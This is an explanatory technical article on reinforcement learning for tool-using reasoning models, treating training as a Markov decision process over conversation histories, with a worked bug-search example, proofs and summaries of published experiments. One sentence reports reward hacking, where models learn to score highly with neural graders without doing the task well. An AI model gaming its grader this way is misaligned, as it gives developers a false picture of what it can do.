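# Reinforcement learning for tool-using reasoning models as a Markov decision process over conversation histories

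## How a reasoning model with tools is trained, and what a Markov decision process is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour rather than from examples of correct behaviour. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already continue text and answer questions. They apply it to models that write long reasoning before answering and call tools, such as search engines or code interpreters, as they work. Researchers usually describe this training as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty that dates from operations research in the 1950s. In the simplest version for language models, the state is the conversation so far, and the only reward is a score at the end.

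### One training episode

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Wang (2025), in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities. For three tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

To generate text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until it draws a stop token or reaches a length limit.

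The model receives a conversation as one flat sequence of this kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, describes the chat template, the code that wraps each message in markers that show whether it came from the developer, the user or the model. Suppose the user asks the model to repair a program that fails its tests. A training episode then runs as follows.

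1. The model writes reasoning, for instance that the crash occurs when the program handles dates and that the fault probably lies in one of two files. Researchers call intermediate text of this sort a chain of thought.
2. The model writes a tool call, a string in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search of the code for the word "date". Software outside the model detects the call, pauses generation and runs the tool.
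3. The software appends the tool's reply to the conversation. The model did not produce these tokens, but everything it writes afterwards can depend on them.
4. The model writes more reasoning, perhaps makes further tool calls, and finishes with an answer or a completed repair.
5. A grader, which may be a test suite, an answer key or another neural network, turns the result into a number.
6. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters behind its probabilities, so that behaviour with high scores becomes more probable.

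A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of model output, ending in a tool call or a final answer. The history is everything in the conversation so far, including the model's reasoning and the tool outputs. A trajectory is a complete history, from the prompt to the end of the episode, and practitioners call a sampled trajectory a rollout. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a single step in compact notation. The model samples reasoning given the goal and the current observation, then samples an action given the goal, observation and reasoning, and the environment returns the next observation.

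Graders can be simple programs. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran code against test cases. It gave a second, equally weighted reward to outputs that kept their reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided neural networks as graders for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly without doing the task well. For each update, the company sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions and compared each output's score with the scores of the other outputs for the same question.

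One of the earliest update rules is REINFORCE, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, present as the foundation for later ones. For an output a to a prompt s, the rule moves the weights in the direction

(reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model assigns to the output, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The baseline is a reference score, such as the average over several attempts. The difference in the brackets is the advantage. The output becomes more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Only tokens generated by the model count as output. Lambert explains that training code masks the prompt so that the model does not learn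 to predict users' messages. The same reasoning applies to tool replies.

### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which comprises everything outside the agent. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard definitions in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An MDP has these parts:

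- a set of states s, the situations in which the agent may have to act;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r, a single number that the environment returns after each action and that is often zero;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay;
- a horizon T, the number of steps after which an episode must end.

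Lambert illustrates the parts of a Markov decision process with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of a room, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target. The physics of the room determines the transition probabilities.

A policy π(a | s) gives a probability to each action in each state. For the thermostat it might be "on below 70°F, otherwise off"; in the training of a language model, the model is the policy. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a given moment,

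G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows that policy. The value of an action in a state is the same expectation with the first action fixed in advance. Learning aims at a policy with the highest expected return.

The policy and the environment together determine how probable each trajectory is. If ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, a trajectory τ has probability

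P(τ) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Training changes only the π factors. The grader is also part of the environment, because Sutton and Barto assign to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. They include the reward computation, even when the agent knows exactly how it works.

A decision process is "Markov" if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto call this "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", meaning that the state has to contain every aspect of the past that matters for the future. If the thermostat's heater needs several minutes to warm up, the temperature alone is not a Markov state, because the next reading also depends on how long the heater has been running. A state that consists of the temperature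 and the running time may well be one.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In an ordinary MDP the agent always knows the current state, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it receives only an observation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as an MDP with a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after an action has led to a new state.

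Memory then becomes important, because a robot that responds only to its latest observation must behave identically in all corridors that look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent maintain a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world, and update it after every action and observation. A correctly computed belief state contains all the information that past actions and observations provide about the present state, so the sequence of belief states is itself Markov.

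Their best-known illustration puts a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Listening loses 1 point and gives the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the door with the prize gains 10 points, and opening the one with the tiger loses 100. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the start and many steps remain, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other. The formalism treats listening like any other action. Listening is worthwhile because better information leads to better rewards later, which is also why a coding agent benefits from searching before it edits.

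### A running example: one bug, two files

A smaller problem of the same kind resembles a tool-using episode. A program has one bug, which is equally likely to be in file A or file B. The agent can patch a file immediately or first run one search, which returns the correct file 90% of the time. After the patch, a final test run gives reward 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

As a POMDP, the problem has a hidden state, the location of the bug, which affects what happens next but appears nowhere in the conversation. The actions are search, patch A and patch B. The search leaves the bug where it is and produces an observation, "A" or "B". With γ = 1, the expected return is simply the probability that the tests pass. An agent that patches at random succeeds with probability 0.5. If it searches and the reply is "A", its belief in file A rises to

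(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

so it succeeds with probability 0.9 if it patches the named file. An agent that could see the bug's location would always succeed. The search is therefore worth 0.4, and the uncertainty that remains after it costs 0.1.

The example also shows how a poor choice of state breaks the Markov property. If the state records that a search took place but omits the reply, patching A passes with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the omitted reply. Including the reply restores the Markov property here. Using the whole history as the state guarantees it in general, and the proof is short.

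Suppose now that a model searches with probability q and, after a search, patches the named file with probability f. Its expected return is

J = 0.5(1 − q) + q[0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)] = 0.5 + 0.4q(2f − 1).

Searching more often raises the return only if f is above one half. A model that ignores the search reply (f = 0.5) gains nothing by searching. If f starts below one half, training on the final score will at first make searches rarer, even though the best policy always searches. If the model never searches (q = 0), its rollouts contain no search replies, so the model can't learn from them how to use one. The final score can reinforce a useful tool call only when the model already makes the call sometimes and follows it with sensible actions.

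### From one response to many steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the first widely used form of reinforcement learning for chat models, needed almost none of this machinery. People compare a model's responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes an environment that presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns a score, and ends the episode. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull brings one payoff and does not affect the next. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time.

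Lambert notes that, compared with standard reinforcement learning, RLHF typically has a horizon of one, the response does not affect the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the main appeal of this one-step, or bandit, view as not having to explore how the environment behaves. The view was a simplification from the start, because InstructGPT's training also penalised the model at every token for departing from its earlier behaviour. Some of the learning signal therefore arrived within the response.

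Reasoning models came next, with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew steadily longer, and DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens partway through. Yet the formal problem had hardly changed, since the model still answered one question with one output and received one score. Wang instead writes reasoning as a many-step MDP whose state is the question and the reasoning steps so far, but each new state is just the old one with the latest step appended, and the model receives nothing from outside until its output is graded.

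OpenAI trained Deep Research, a system from February 2025, on tasks that require a web browser and Python (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*). With these tools, the next input depends on a web page or a program's output as well as on the model's text. Zhang and colleagues build their survey on this difference. They describe the older training as a "degenerate" MDP with a single step, and agentic training, in which the model acts repeatedly in an environment, as a POMDP with many steps. The table shows this contrast alongside the bug example.

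| Element | One-response training | Agentic training | Bug example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | A world state, visible only through observations | The bug's location |
| Actions | Text | Text, tool calls and changes to the environment | Search, patch A, patch B |
| Transition | The response always ends the episode | The next state may be uncertain | A search leaves the bug in place; a patch leads to the final test |
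| Reward | One score for the response | A task reward, with optional scores for progress | 1 or 0 after the final test |
| Steps | One | More than one | One or two |
| Objective | Expected score | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Probability of a pass |

A later survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), makes much the same distinction between responses treated as independent instances during training and a continuing loop of action and feedback.

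The contrast holds for transitions but less well for rewards. Zhang and colleagues give agentic training step-by-step rewards and a discount factor strictly below 1, but several recent systems use neither. In *ProgAgent* (2026), a program checks the result and returns a binary reward at the end of the episode. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) starts from a POMDP with a discount factor, then replaces the discounted return with the final reward alone. A long episode with tools can therefore have the same reward structure as the bandit problem, with a single number for everything the model did.

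Their notation also has the agent choose its action from the current observation. Taken literally, this leaves the agent without the memory that Kaelbling and colleagues showed it needs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines the policy more exactly, as depending on the whole sequence of past observations and actions. This is closer to how a language model works, since the model's input normally includes the earlier conversation.

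Researchers disagree on whether to call the process partially observable. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on agents for software engineering, presents it as an ordinary MDP whose state is the prompt plus all tool calls and outputs so far. The disagreement is mostly about what the word "state" covers. In *ProgAgent*, the state has an environment component and an interaction component. The location of the bug belongs to the environment component and the search reply to the interaction component, so a model that receives only the conversation has access to only the interaction component. The conversation alone can still serve as the state of an exact MDP if it has the Markov property.

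## The conversation history as the state

The conversation has the Markov property if the state includes the complete history. This choice of state turns the partially observable problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, called the history MDP. The conversion is exact, and the proof takes only a few lines of probability, but the history MDP has an enormous number of states.

### How a history grows

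The first history, h₀, is the prompt. At step t the model writes an output aₜ, taken here to be one whole turn: some reasoning followed by a tool call. The software runs the tool, obtains a reply oₜ₊₁ and appends both pieces:

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

After the model writes a turn, the software appends that exact text to the conversation history with probability 1. The model samples its tokens at random, but that randomness is part of the policy, not the transition. The tool's reply is uncertain even when the model's turn is known, either because the tool behaves randomly or because the reply depends on something outside the conversation, such as the contents of an unopened file. A mathematics problem without tools has no tool replies, so every transition is deterministic.

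### Why the history MDP is exact

We start from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with hidden state z, for instance all the files and running processes on a machine. An action a in hidden state z leads to a new hidden state z′ and a reply o with probability p(z′, o | z, a). The model chooses its actions from the history h alone, with probabilities π(a | h). The proof has five steps.

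1. **The belief.** Let b(z | h) be the probability that the hidden state is z, given the history h. To compute it, take every sequence of hidden states that could have accompanied h, and multiply the probability of the start by the factors π(a₀ | h₀), p(z₁, o₁ | z₀, a₀), π(a₁ | h₁) and so on. The π factors depend only on the text, so they are the same for every hidden sequence and cancel when the products are normalised to sum to 1. The belief therefore depends on the environment and the history, but not on the policy.
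2. **The action adds no information.** The model picks a without access to z. Given h, the choice of a reveals nothing more about z, so P(z | h, a) = b(z | h).
3. **The reply.** Averaging over the hidden state gives the probability of each reply, P(o | h, a) = Σ_z b(z | h) · p(o | z, a), where p(o | z, a) is the sum of p(z′, o | z, a) over all z′.
4. **The next history.** The history (h, a, o) follows h and a with probability P(o | h, a), and no other history can follow. Earlier histories are just the opening parts of h, so conditioning on them as well changes nothing. This is the Markov property.
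5. **The return.** A complete trajectory has probability ρ(h₀) · π(a₀ | h₀) · P(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · …, exactly as in the POMDP. If the reward for each step is its average over the hidden state, expected returns agree too.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* writes this trajectory probability as an integral over all sequences of hidden states. Evaluating the integral gives the product in step 5.

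Every policy that reads only the history therefore has the same expected return in both processes, so the best of these policies are the same in both. The equivalence does not extend to policies that read the hidden state. In the bug example, such a policy would always pass the tests, while the best policy in the history MDP passes 90% of the time.

### The belief after a search

In the bug example, the first search returns "A" or "B" with equal probability, and after the reply "A" the belief is 0.9 for file A and 0.1 for file B. Suppose now that the agent may search again, and that each reply is independently correct 90% of the time. Step 3 gives the chance of a second "A":

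0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.82 only because the history now contains a clue. The bug is still in the same file, and the tool works as before. If the second reply is "B", the two clues cancel and the probability returns to 0.5 for each file.

A reply can shift the belief even when nothing seems to have happened. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three, and each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way. If it moves east twice and doesn't see the goal either time, the probability that it is in the easternmost cell rises from 0.333 to 0.450 and then to 0.736. A code search that finds no matches is informative for the same reason.

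The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that once it is known, the rest of the data doesn't help predict what comes next. The history MDP exists whether or not the model or the trainer computes the belief. They usually couldn't compute it, because doing so requires perfect knowledge of the environment's dynamics, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. A language model receives the text and may or may not learn to act as if it had computed the belief.

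### Rewards that depend on hidden facts

Graders often use information that the agent never receives. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026) train a coding agent on hidden test cases and also discuss a judge, another language model with privileged information about the correct solution. They nevertheless assume that the sequence of past observations and actions fully defines the state.

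The assumption is legitimate because the history MDP replaces the reward by its expected value,

r̄(h, a) = Σ_z b(z | h) · r(z, a).

After the reply "A", the bug is in file A with probability 0.9. A patch to file A scores 1 if the bug is there and 0 if it is not, so its reward in the history MDP is the expected score, 0.9. The trainer records a 1 in about nine such episodes out of ten and a 0 in the other. After a 0, the update will usually make a sensible patch less probable, but these errors average out over many episodes. REINFORCE multiplies the score by ∇ log π(a | h), which is fixed once the history and action are fixed. Replacing the score with its average for that history and action therefore leaves the expected update unchanged and removes only noise.

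The belief in this reward formula comes from the environment's true probabilities, not from anything the agent asserts. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the reward looks odd, since the agent appears to earn it "for merely believing that it is in good states", but a model cannot raise r̄ by writing that it is confident unless the grader gives credit for such statements.

Hidden criteria limit what any policy can achieve. If half of all tasks with a given description require an error message and the other half an empty result, a policy that cannot find out which is required will pass at most half the time. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, removed tasks of roughly this kind from their training data because the agent would have had to guess particular identifier names to pass the tests.

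The average also depends on which tasks the trainer might draw. If a prompt occurs with only one program and one set of tests, it already determines where the bug is, and a model that had memorised the prompt could skip the search. Golubev and colleagues sample ten trajectories for each problem, all from the same repository snapshot, so the bug stays in the same place throughout the group. The belief of 0.9 applies to a new program, where the model's only information about the program is the search reply.

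### Is the Markov property empty here?

One objection is that the Markov property is trivial here, because a state that contains the entire history satisfies it for any process. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, writes value equations over histories without assuming that the environment is Markov.

The Markov property is not specific to language models or tools. The complete record of a machine's memory would also satisfy it, but a coding agent could not read that record. The conversation history is useful as the state because it is normally the model's input, which gives the policy access to the state of an exact MDP. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a robot that sees a camera image but not its own velocity, so two identical images can lead to different outcomes after the same action.

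Sinha and Mahajan explain that an agent with perfect recall of its history loses nothing by using a deterministic policy, whereas an agent with limited memory may do better with a randomized one. Kaelbling and colleagues note that in an episode of fixed length, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. A policy that reads the full history needs no separate clock, because it can count the steps taken from the text.

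The transition probabilities P(o | h, a) do not change as the policy improves, which is the other substantive part of the result. This property, established in Step 1 of the proof, fails if the environment changes during training.

With these conditions in place, the best achievable value of a history satisfies the usual recursion, called a Bellman equation. For rewards without discounting it is

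V(h) = max over a of { r̄(h, a) + Σ_o P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o) },

with V equal to zero once the episode has ended. In the bug example with one search, V is 0.9 after either reply, so a search is worth 0.9 at the start, against 0.5 for an immediate patch.

### The tree of histories

Hutter points out that the right-hand side of this recursion always refers to a longer history than the left. In an ordinary MDP, the same states appear on both sides of the Bellman equation, and a learner can return to a state many times and count what follows. Histories form a tree in which each has exactly one predecessor, and an episode is a single path away from the root. No history recurs within an episode, which Hutter says rules out any learning method based on how often states are visited.

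Different episodes can share a history, and they often do at the start, when several attempts have the same prompt. They soon diverge. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 1,000 tokens is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that a trained model would never write. But even if the model had only two sensible choices at each of 1,000 positions, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰¹. DeepSeek used 512 outputs per update when it trained R1-Zero, so ten million updates would sample about five billion outputs.

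*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) concludes that using the complete history is "always sufficient but not very useful", because it is hard or impossible to learn how the environment behaves as a function of histories. This is too pessimistic for a pretrained language model, which uses the same weights for every history. An update after one conversation therefore changes the model's behaviour in others. A model that learns to follow a search reply in one program may do the same in a program it has never seen.

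In the history MDP, two conversations that differ only by a comma are separate states, with no measure of how similar they are. Learning therefore depends entirely on generalisation between histories, which the formalism does not describe. The model's architecture and earlier training determine which conversations it treats alike.

### Merging equivalent histories

A more compact state would group histories that have the same future. Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which this grouping loses nothing, and they call a compact state that meets both an information state. Given the next action, the compact state must predict both the expected reward and the next compact state as well as the full history does.

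The bug example has one. Each reply of "A" multiplies the odds that the bug is in A by 9, and each reply of "B" divides them by 9. If "A" leads by d replies, the belief in A is

9ᵈ / (9ᵈ + 1),

whatever the order of the replies. Ten searches can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of replies but only 11 different leads. For an agent that searches a fixed number of times and then patches, the lead and the number of searches so far are a sufficient state.

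Keeping only the latest reply would not be enough. The sequences "A, A" and "B, A" end with the same reply, but the belief in A is about 0.988 after the first and 0.5 after the second. Sinha and Mahajan use a window of recent observations as their simplest example of a summary that fails the conditions.

Hutter proves that merging histories into compact states preserves the values and the best policy if all histories mapped to the same state give the same probabilities for the next state and reward. Let δ be the largest difference between the value of an action after a full history and its value in the corresponding compact state. Since the rewards and transitions agree, these values can differ only through later values, which are multiplied by the discount factor γ. Hence δ ≤ γδ, and because γ is below 1, δ must be zero. For episodes of limited length without discounting, working backwards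 from the last step gives the same result. Hutter's main theorem also allows some mergers that do not predict the next state correctly, as long as the compact states can represent the solution.

In a general environment, it may not be possible to merge different histories into one state. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that in general no sufficient statistic is simpler than the history itself. Particular tasks have compact states because of their structure. In chess, for example, the position on the board makes most of the game's past irrelevant.

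Some training methods treat different histories as the same state only when comparing outcomes, while the policy still reads the history. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng et al., 2026) uses a rule from an earlier method, GiGPO, that compares actions taken after identical observations in different trajectories, such as the same page of an online shop. In the paper's tests on the shopping benchmark WebShop, the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model was 71.9% with GiGPO and 50.0% with GRPO, a method that compares only whole trajectories. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rates were much closer, at 68.0% and 66.4%. Comparing actions by page is exact only if the current page captures everything relevant, and two agents on the same page may have seen different alternatives earlier.

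### An experiment with compact states

In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) test how much a compact state helps. They argue that the growing history is a main reason reinforcement learning tends to refine abilities language models already have and seldom adds new ones.

Yuan and Xie's introductory example is a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions at each. The correct action advances the lock by one position, and the wrong one resets it to the start. They trained two small neural networks with the same algorithm. The network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one that received the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. The first network had only ten inputs to learn about, but the second had to learn that very different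 lists of actions can leave the lock in the same position.

For the main experiments, Yuan and Xie trained two language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on three puzzles: Sudoku; Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; and Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs. After brief supervised training, the models went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. Yuan and Xie compared three forms of input: the initial board and the list of moves, the current board alone, and a full record of every board and move. The boards came from the real puzzle during training and from a separately trained model's predictions during testing.

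The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with 128 attempts per puzzle, on puzzles of the same difficulty as in training.

| Model | Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Initial board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Every board and move | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Initial board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
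| Qwen2.5-3B | Every board and move | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

The current board gave the best result in all six comparisons. It also extended the range of puzzles a model could solve at all. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B with the current board solved 11% of the Futoshiki puzzles at least once in 128 attempts; afterwards it solved 85%. With the list of moves, the share rose only from 5% to 7%.

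Models do worse with the list of moves than with the current board, mostly because they have to reconstruct the board. A tool-using agent is often in a better position because its history contains the tools' replies as well as its own actions, so the full record is a closer comparison. Using the full record recovers much of the loss, but the remaining gap is still considerable. On Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B scored 44.4% with the full record and 75.0% with the current board. Since the full record includes the current board, the difference must come from learning rather than missing information. On harder Sudoku puzzles, however, Qwen2.5-3B did slightly better with the full record, scoring 57.1% against 56.4%.

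Two further experiments by Yuan and Xie suggest why learning from histories is difficult. In the first, they replaced the final score with the exact advantage of every move, which removes most of the problem of working out which moves were good. Qwen2.5-3B still solved only 28.9% of Sudoku puzzles from the list of moves, against 83.4% from the current board, so the list also makes it harder to generalise. In the second, they trained the models only on example solutions. Qwen3-4B then reached 57.9% on Futoshiki from the list of moves, compared with 0.1% with reinforcement learning. Models can evidently use histories as inputs, and much of the trouble arises when they have to find good moves by themselves.

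Yuan and Xie also bound how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. The bounds depend on how much more often the best policy reaches a given situation than the policy in training does. This ratio can grow exponentially if situations are histories, roughly as |A|ᴴ for |A| actions and H steps, but it can remain small if they are compact states. Using compact states adds an error of at most 2H³ε when the model that predicts the next state is wrong with probability ε. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning from histories must be this slow.

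Yuan and Xie's experiments leave out reasoning models, which this training mostly concerns. They switched off chain-of-thought reasoning because a model allowed to reason tended to work out future boards in its own text. A reasoning model can thus write a compact state into its history. The puzzles are also deterministic and fully visible, so the right compact state is obvious. For debugging, they propose using a snapshot of the code together with relevant logs as the state. In the bug example, a search changes no file, so the snapshot is sufficient only if the logs include the search reply. They also warn that shortening a history, for instance by summarising it, does not guarantee the Markov property.

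### One set-up, two names

The proof shows that when a policy reads the history, calling the problem a POMDP or an MDP is a matter of convenience. Golubev and colleagues use a POMDP, with the file system, source code and running processes as the hidden state. Ma and colleagues also use a POMDP, while Frans and colleagues use an MDP for a coding agent with a very similar loop. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) start from an MDP and note that a POMDP becomes equivalent to an MDP if its states are histories.

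The POMDP keeps the bug's location separate from the clues about it, so it is more convenient for asking how much a better tool would help. Value functions and policy gradients apply directly to the MDP, which makes it more convenient for deriving a learning algorithm.

Papers that call the state the conversation history can still differ on what that history includes. Hong and colleagues split each action into a thought and an environment action, and their transition appends only the environment action and the reply. Omitting the thought does not affect predictions of the next reply, because the thought changed nothing outside the conversation, but it matters for a policy whose next action depends on what it wrote earlier.

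### What has to hold

The proof assumed a single starting distribution and a single rule p(z′, o | z, a) for every episode. The environment may be random, but its probabilities must stay the same during training. For example, a test that fails at random in 10% of runs only adds noise to the reward, but a test that depends on an outside website can change its behavior partway through training, and then the same history and action no longer have the same expected reward.

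Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results, which they attribute mostly to calls to external services and floating-point inaccuracies. This and their other filters reduced the data set from 21,336 tasks to 7,249. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a similar precaution for failures of the training system. If the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, fails to start, the trainers exclude the task from the reward calculation and the update.

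Each episode must start with nothing carried over from earlier ones. If an agent's edits remained on disk, the starting state of a later episode would depend on what earlier policies had done, and identical prompts could lead to different replies for reasons not recorded in any single history. Golubev and colleagues avoid this by starting every task from a snapshot of the repository. Episodes can still influence one another in less obvious ways that a fresh container does not prevent.

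Finally, real time must not matter, or must matter in the same way in every episode. A history records the order of events but usually not how long they took, so a tool that times out when the servers are busy can give different replies after identical text. If such delays follow a stable pattern, the server load can count as part of the hidden state, and the proof needs no changes. If they depend on how many other episodes are running, or become rarer when the developer buys faster hardware, the transition probabilities shift during training. Limits on tokens or turns do not cause this problem, because the text determines how much of the budget the model has used. This holds even when many trajectories reach a limit, as about 20% did in *SWE-Master* before the trainers changed the procedure.

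## What counts as one action: a token, a turn or a whole response

So far, each turn in the history MDP has counted as one action. But a language model samples one token at a time, and the RLHF literature often treats a whole response as one action. All three divisions assign the same probability to the same text. The choice between them matters when a training method discounts rewards or learns to predict them, because both depend on what counts as a step.

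### Three ways to divide the same text

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the decision process at the token level. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, the action is one token from the vocabulary, and the transition appends that token. This definition covers a single response without tools, so every transition is deterministic. In a tool-using episode, a token that completes a tool call also runs the tool, and the next state includes the tool's reply.

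At the turn level, *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the interaction history and the action as a token sequence of variable length, such as a shopping agent's complete search command for a black queen-sized bed. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training existing agents, likewise defines an action as the full output of one model call. The model's input there is only an observation of the state, and this observation may be a summary or a filled-in template. The table below assumes that the input is the full history.

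When a whole response counts as one action, the problem is a contextual bandit, in which the reward depends on both the context (the prompt) and the action (the response).

| Element | Token-level | Turn-level | Response-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The history plus the tokens of the current turn so far | The history at the start of a turn | The prompt |
| Action | One token | All tokens up to a tool call or final answer | The complete response |
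| Transition | Append the token; after a completed tool call, also append the reply | Append the turn and the tool's reply | None; the episode ends |
| Horizon | Number of tokens the model writes | Number of turns | 1 |

A single training system can mix these levels. Rafailov and colleagues point out that in standard RLHF the reward model scores each response as a whole, as in a bandit problem, while the reinforcement learning algorithm estimates values and updates the policy token by token.

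The response-level model does not directly fit an episode with tools, because tool replies arrive partway through. Trainers can still treat the whole interaction as one action. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for agents, lists this option alongside treating each token or each turn as an action.

### Why the levels agree

The probability of a turn a after the history h, π(a | h), is the product of the next-token probabilities of its tokens. Each trajectory therefore has the same probability in the token-level model as in the turn-level model. Without discounting, each policy also has the same expected return in both models, however long the turns are.

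Discounting requires more care. Zhou and colleagues construct a token-level MDP that matches a turn-level MDP with discount factor γ, under four conditions:

- The policy writes each turn token by token, so the product above holds.
- Every turn has the same length L, with padding tokens after shorter turns.
- The discount per token is γ^(1/L), so that L tokens together produce a discount of γ.
- The environment gives its reward at the end of the turn.

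They then state that any such policy has the same value in both models at the start of a turn. This is exact up to a constant. A reward that comes with the last token is L − 1 token steps away from the start of the turn, so the token-level value is γ^((L−1)/L) times the turn-level value. The factor is the same for all policies and histories, so it does not affect which policy is best. For a completed turn the match is exact. If the turn earns reward r and leads to history h′, its token-level value at the last token is

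r + γ^(1/L) · γ^((L−1)/L) · V(h′) = r + γV(h′),

where V is the turn-level value.

Real turns vary greatly in length, and trainers do not pad them in this way. If one turn has 20 tokens and another has 2,000, no single discount per token reproduces a discount per turn unless γ = 1.

REINFORCE also makes the same update whether the code treats a turn as one action or as L single-token actions, provided every token in the turn receives that turn's advantage. This is because the turn's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so ∇ log π(a | h) is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities.

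Rafailov and colleagues prove a related result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats each response as one action. They derive the same training loss at the token level by showing that, under the best policy π\*, the total reward of a response is

V\*(prompt) + β · Σ log [π\*(token) / π_ref(token)],

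where each probability is conditional on the preceding text, π_ref is the model before this training and β sets the penalty for departing from it. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V\* cancels in the comparison. The derivation needs deterministic transitions, because the intermediate values cancel only if the next state is certain. An unpredictable tool reply would leave a remainder.

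### Discounting by token or by turn

In an episode of 50 turns with 40 tokens each, a discount factor of 0.99 applied once per turn reduces the weight of a final reward to 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 at the start. Applied once per token, it reduces that weight to 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 billionths, because the reward is 2,000 tokens away. A discount factor of about 0.99975 per token would match the turn-level weight.

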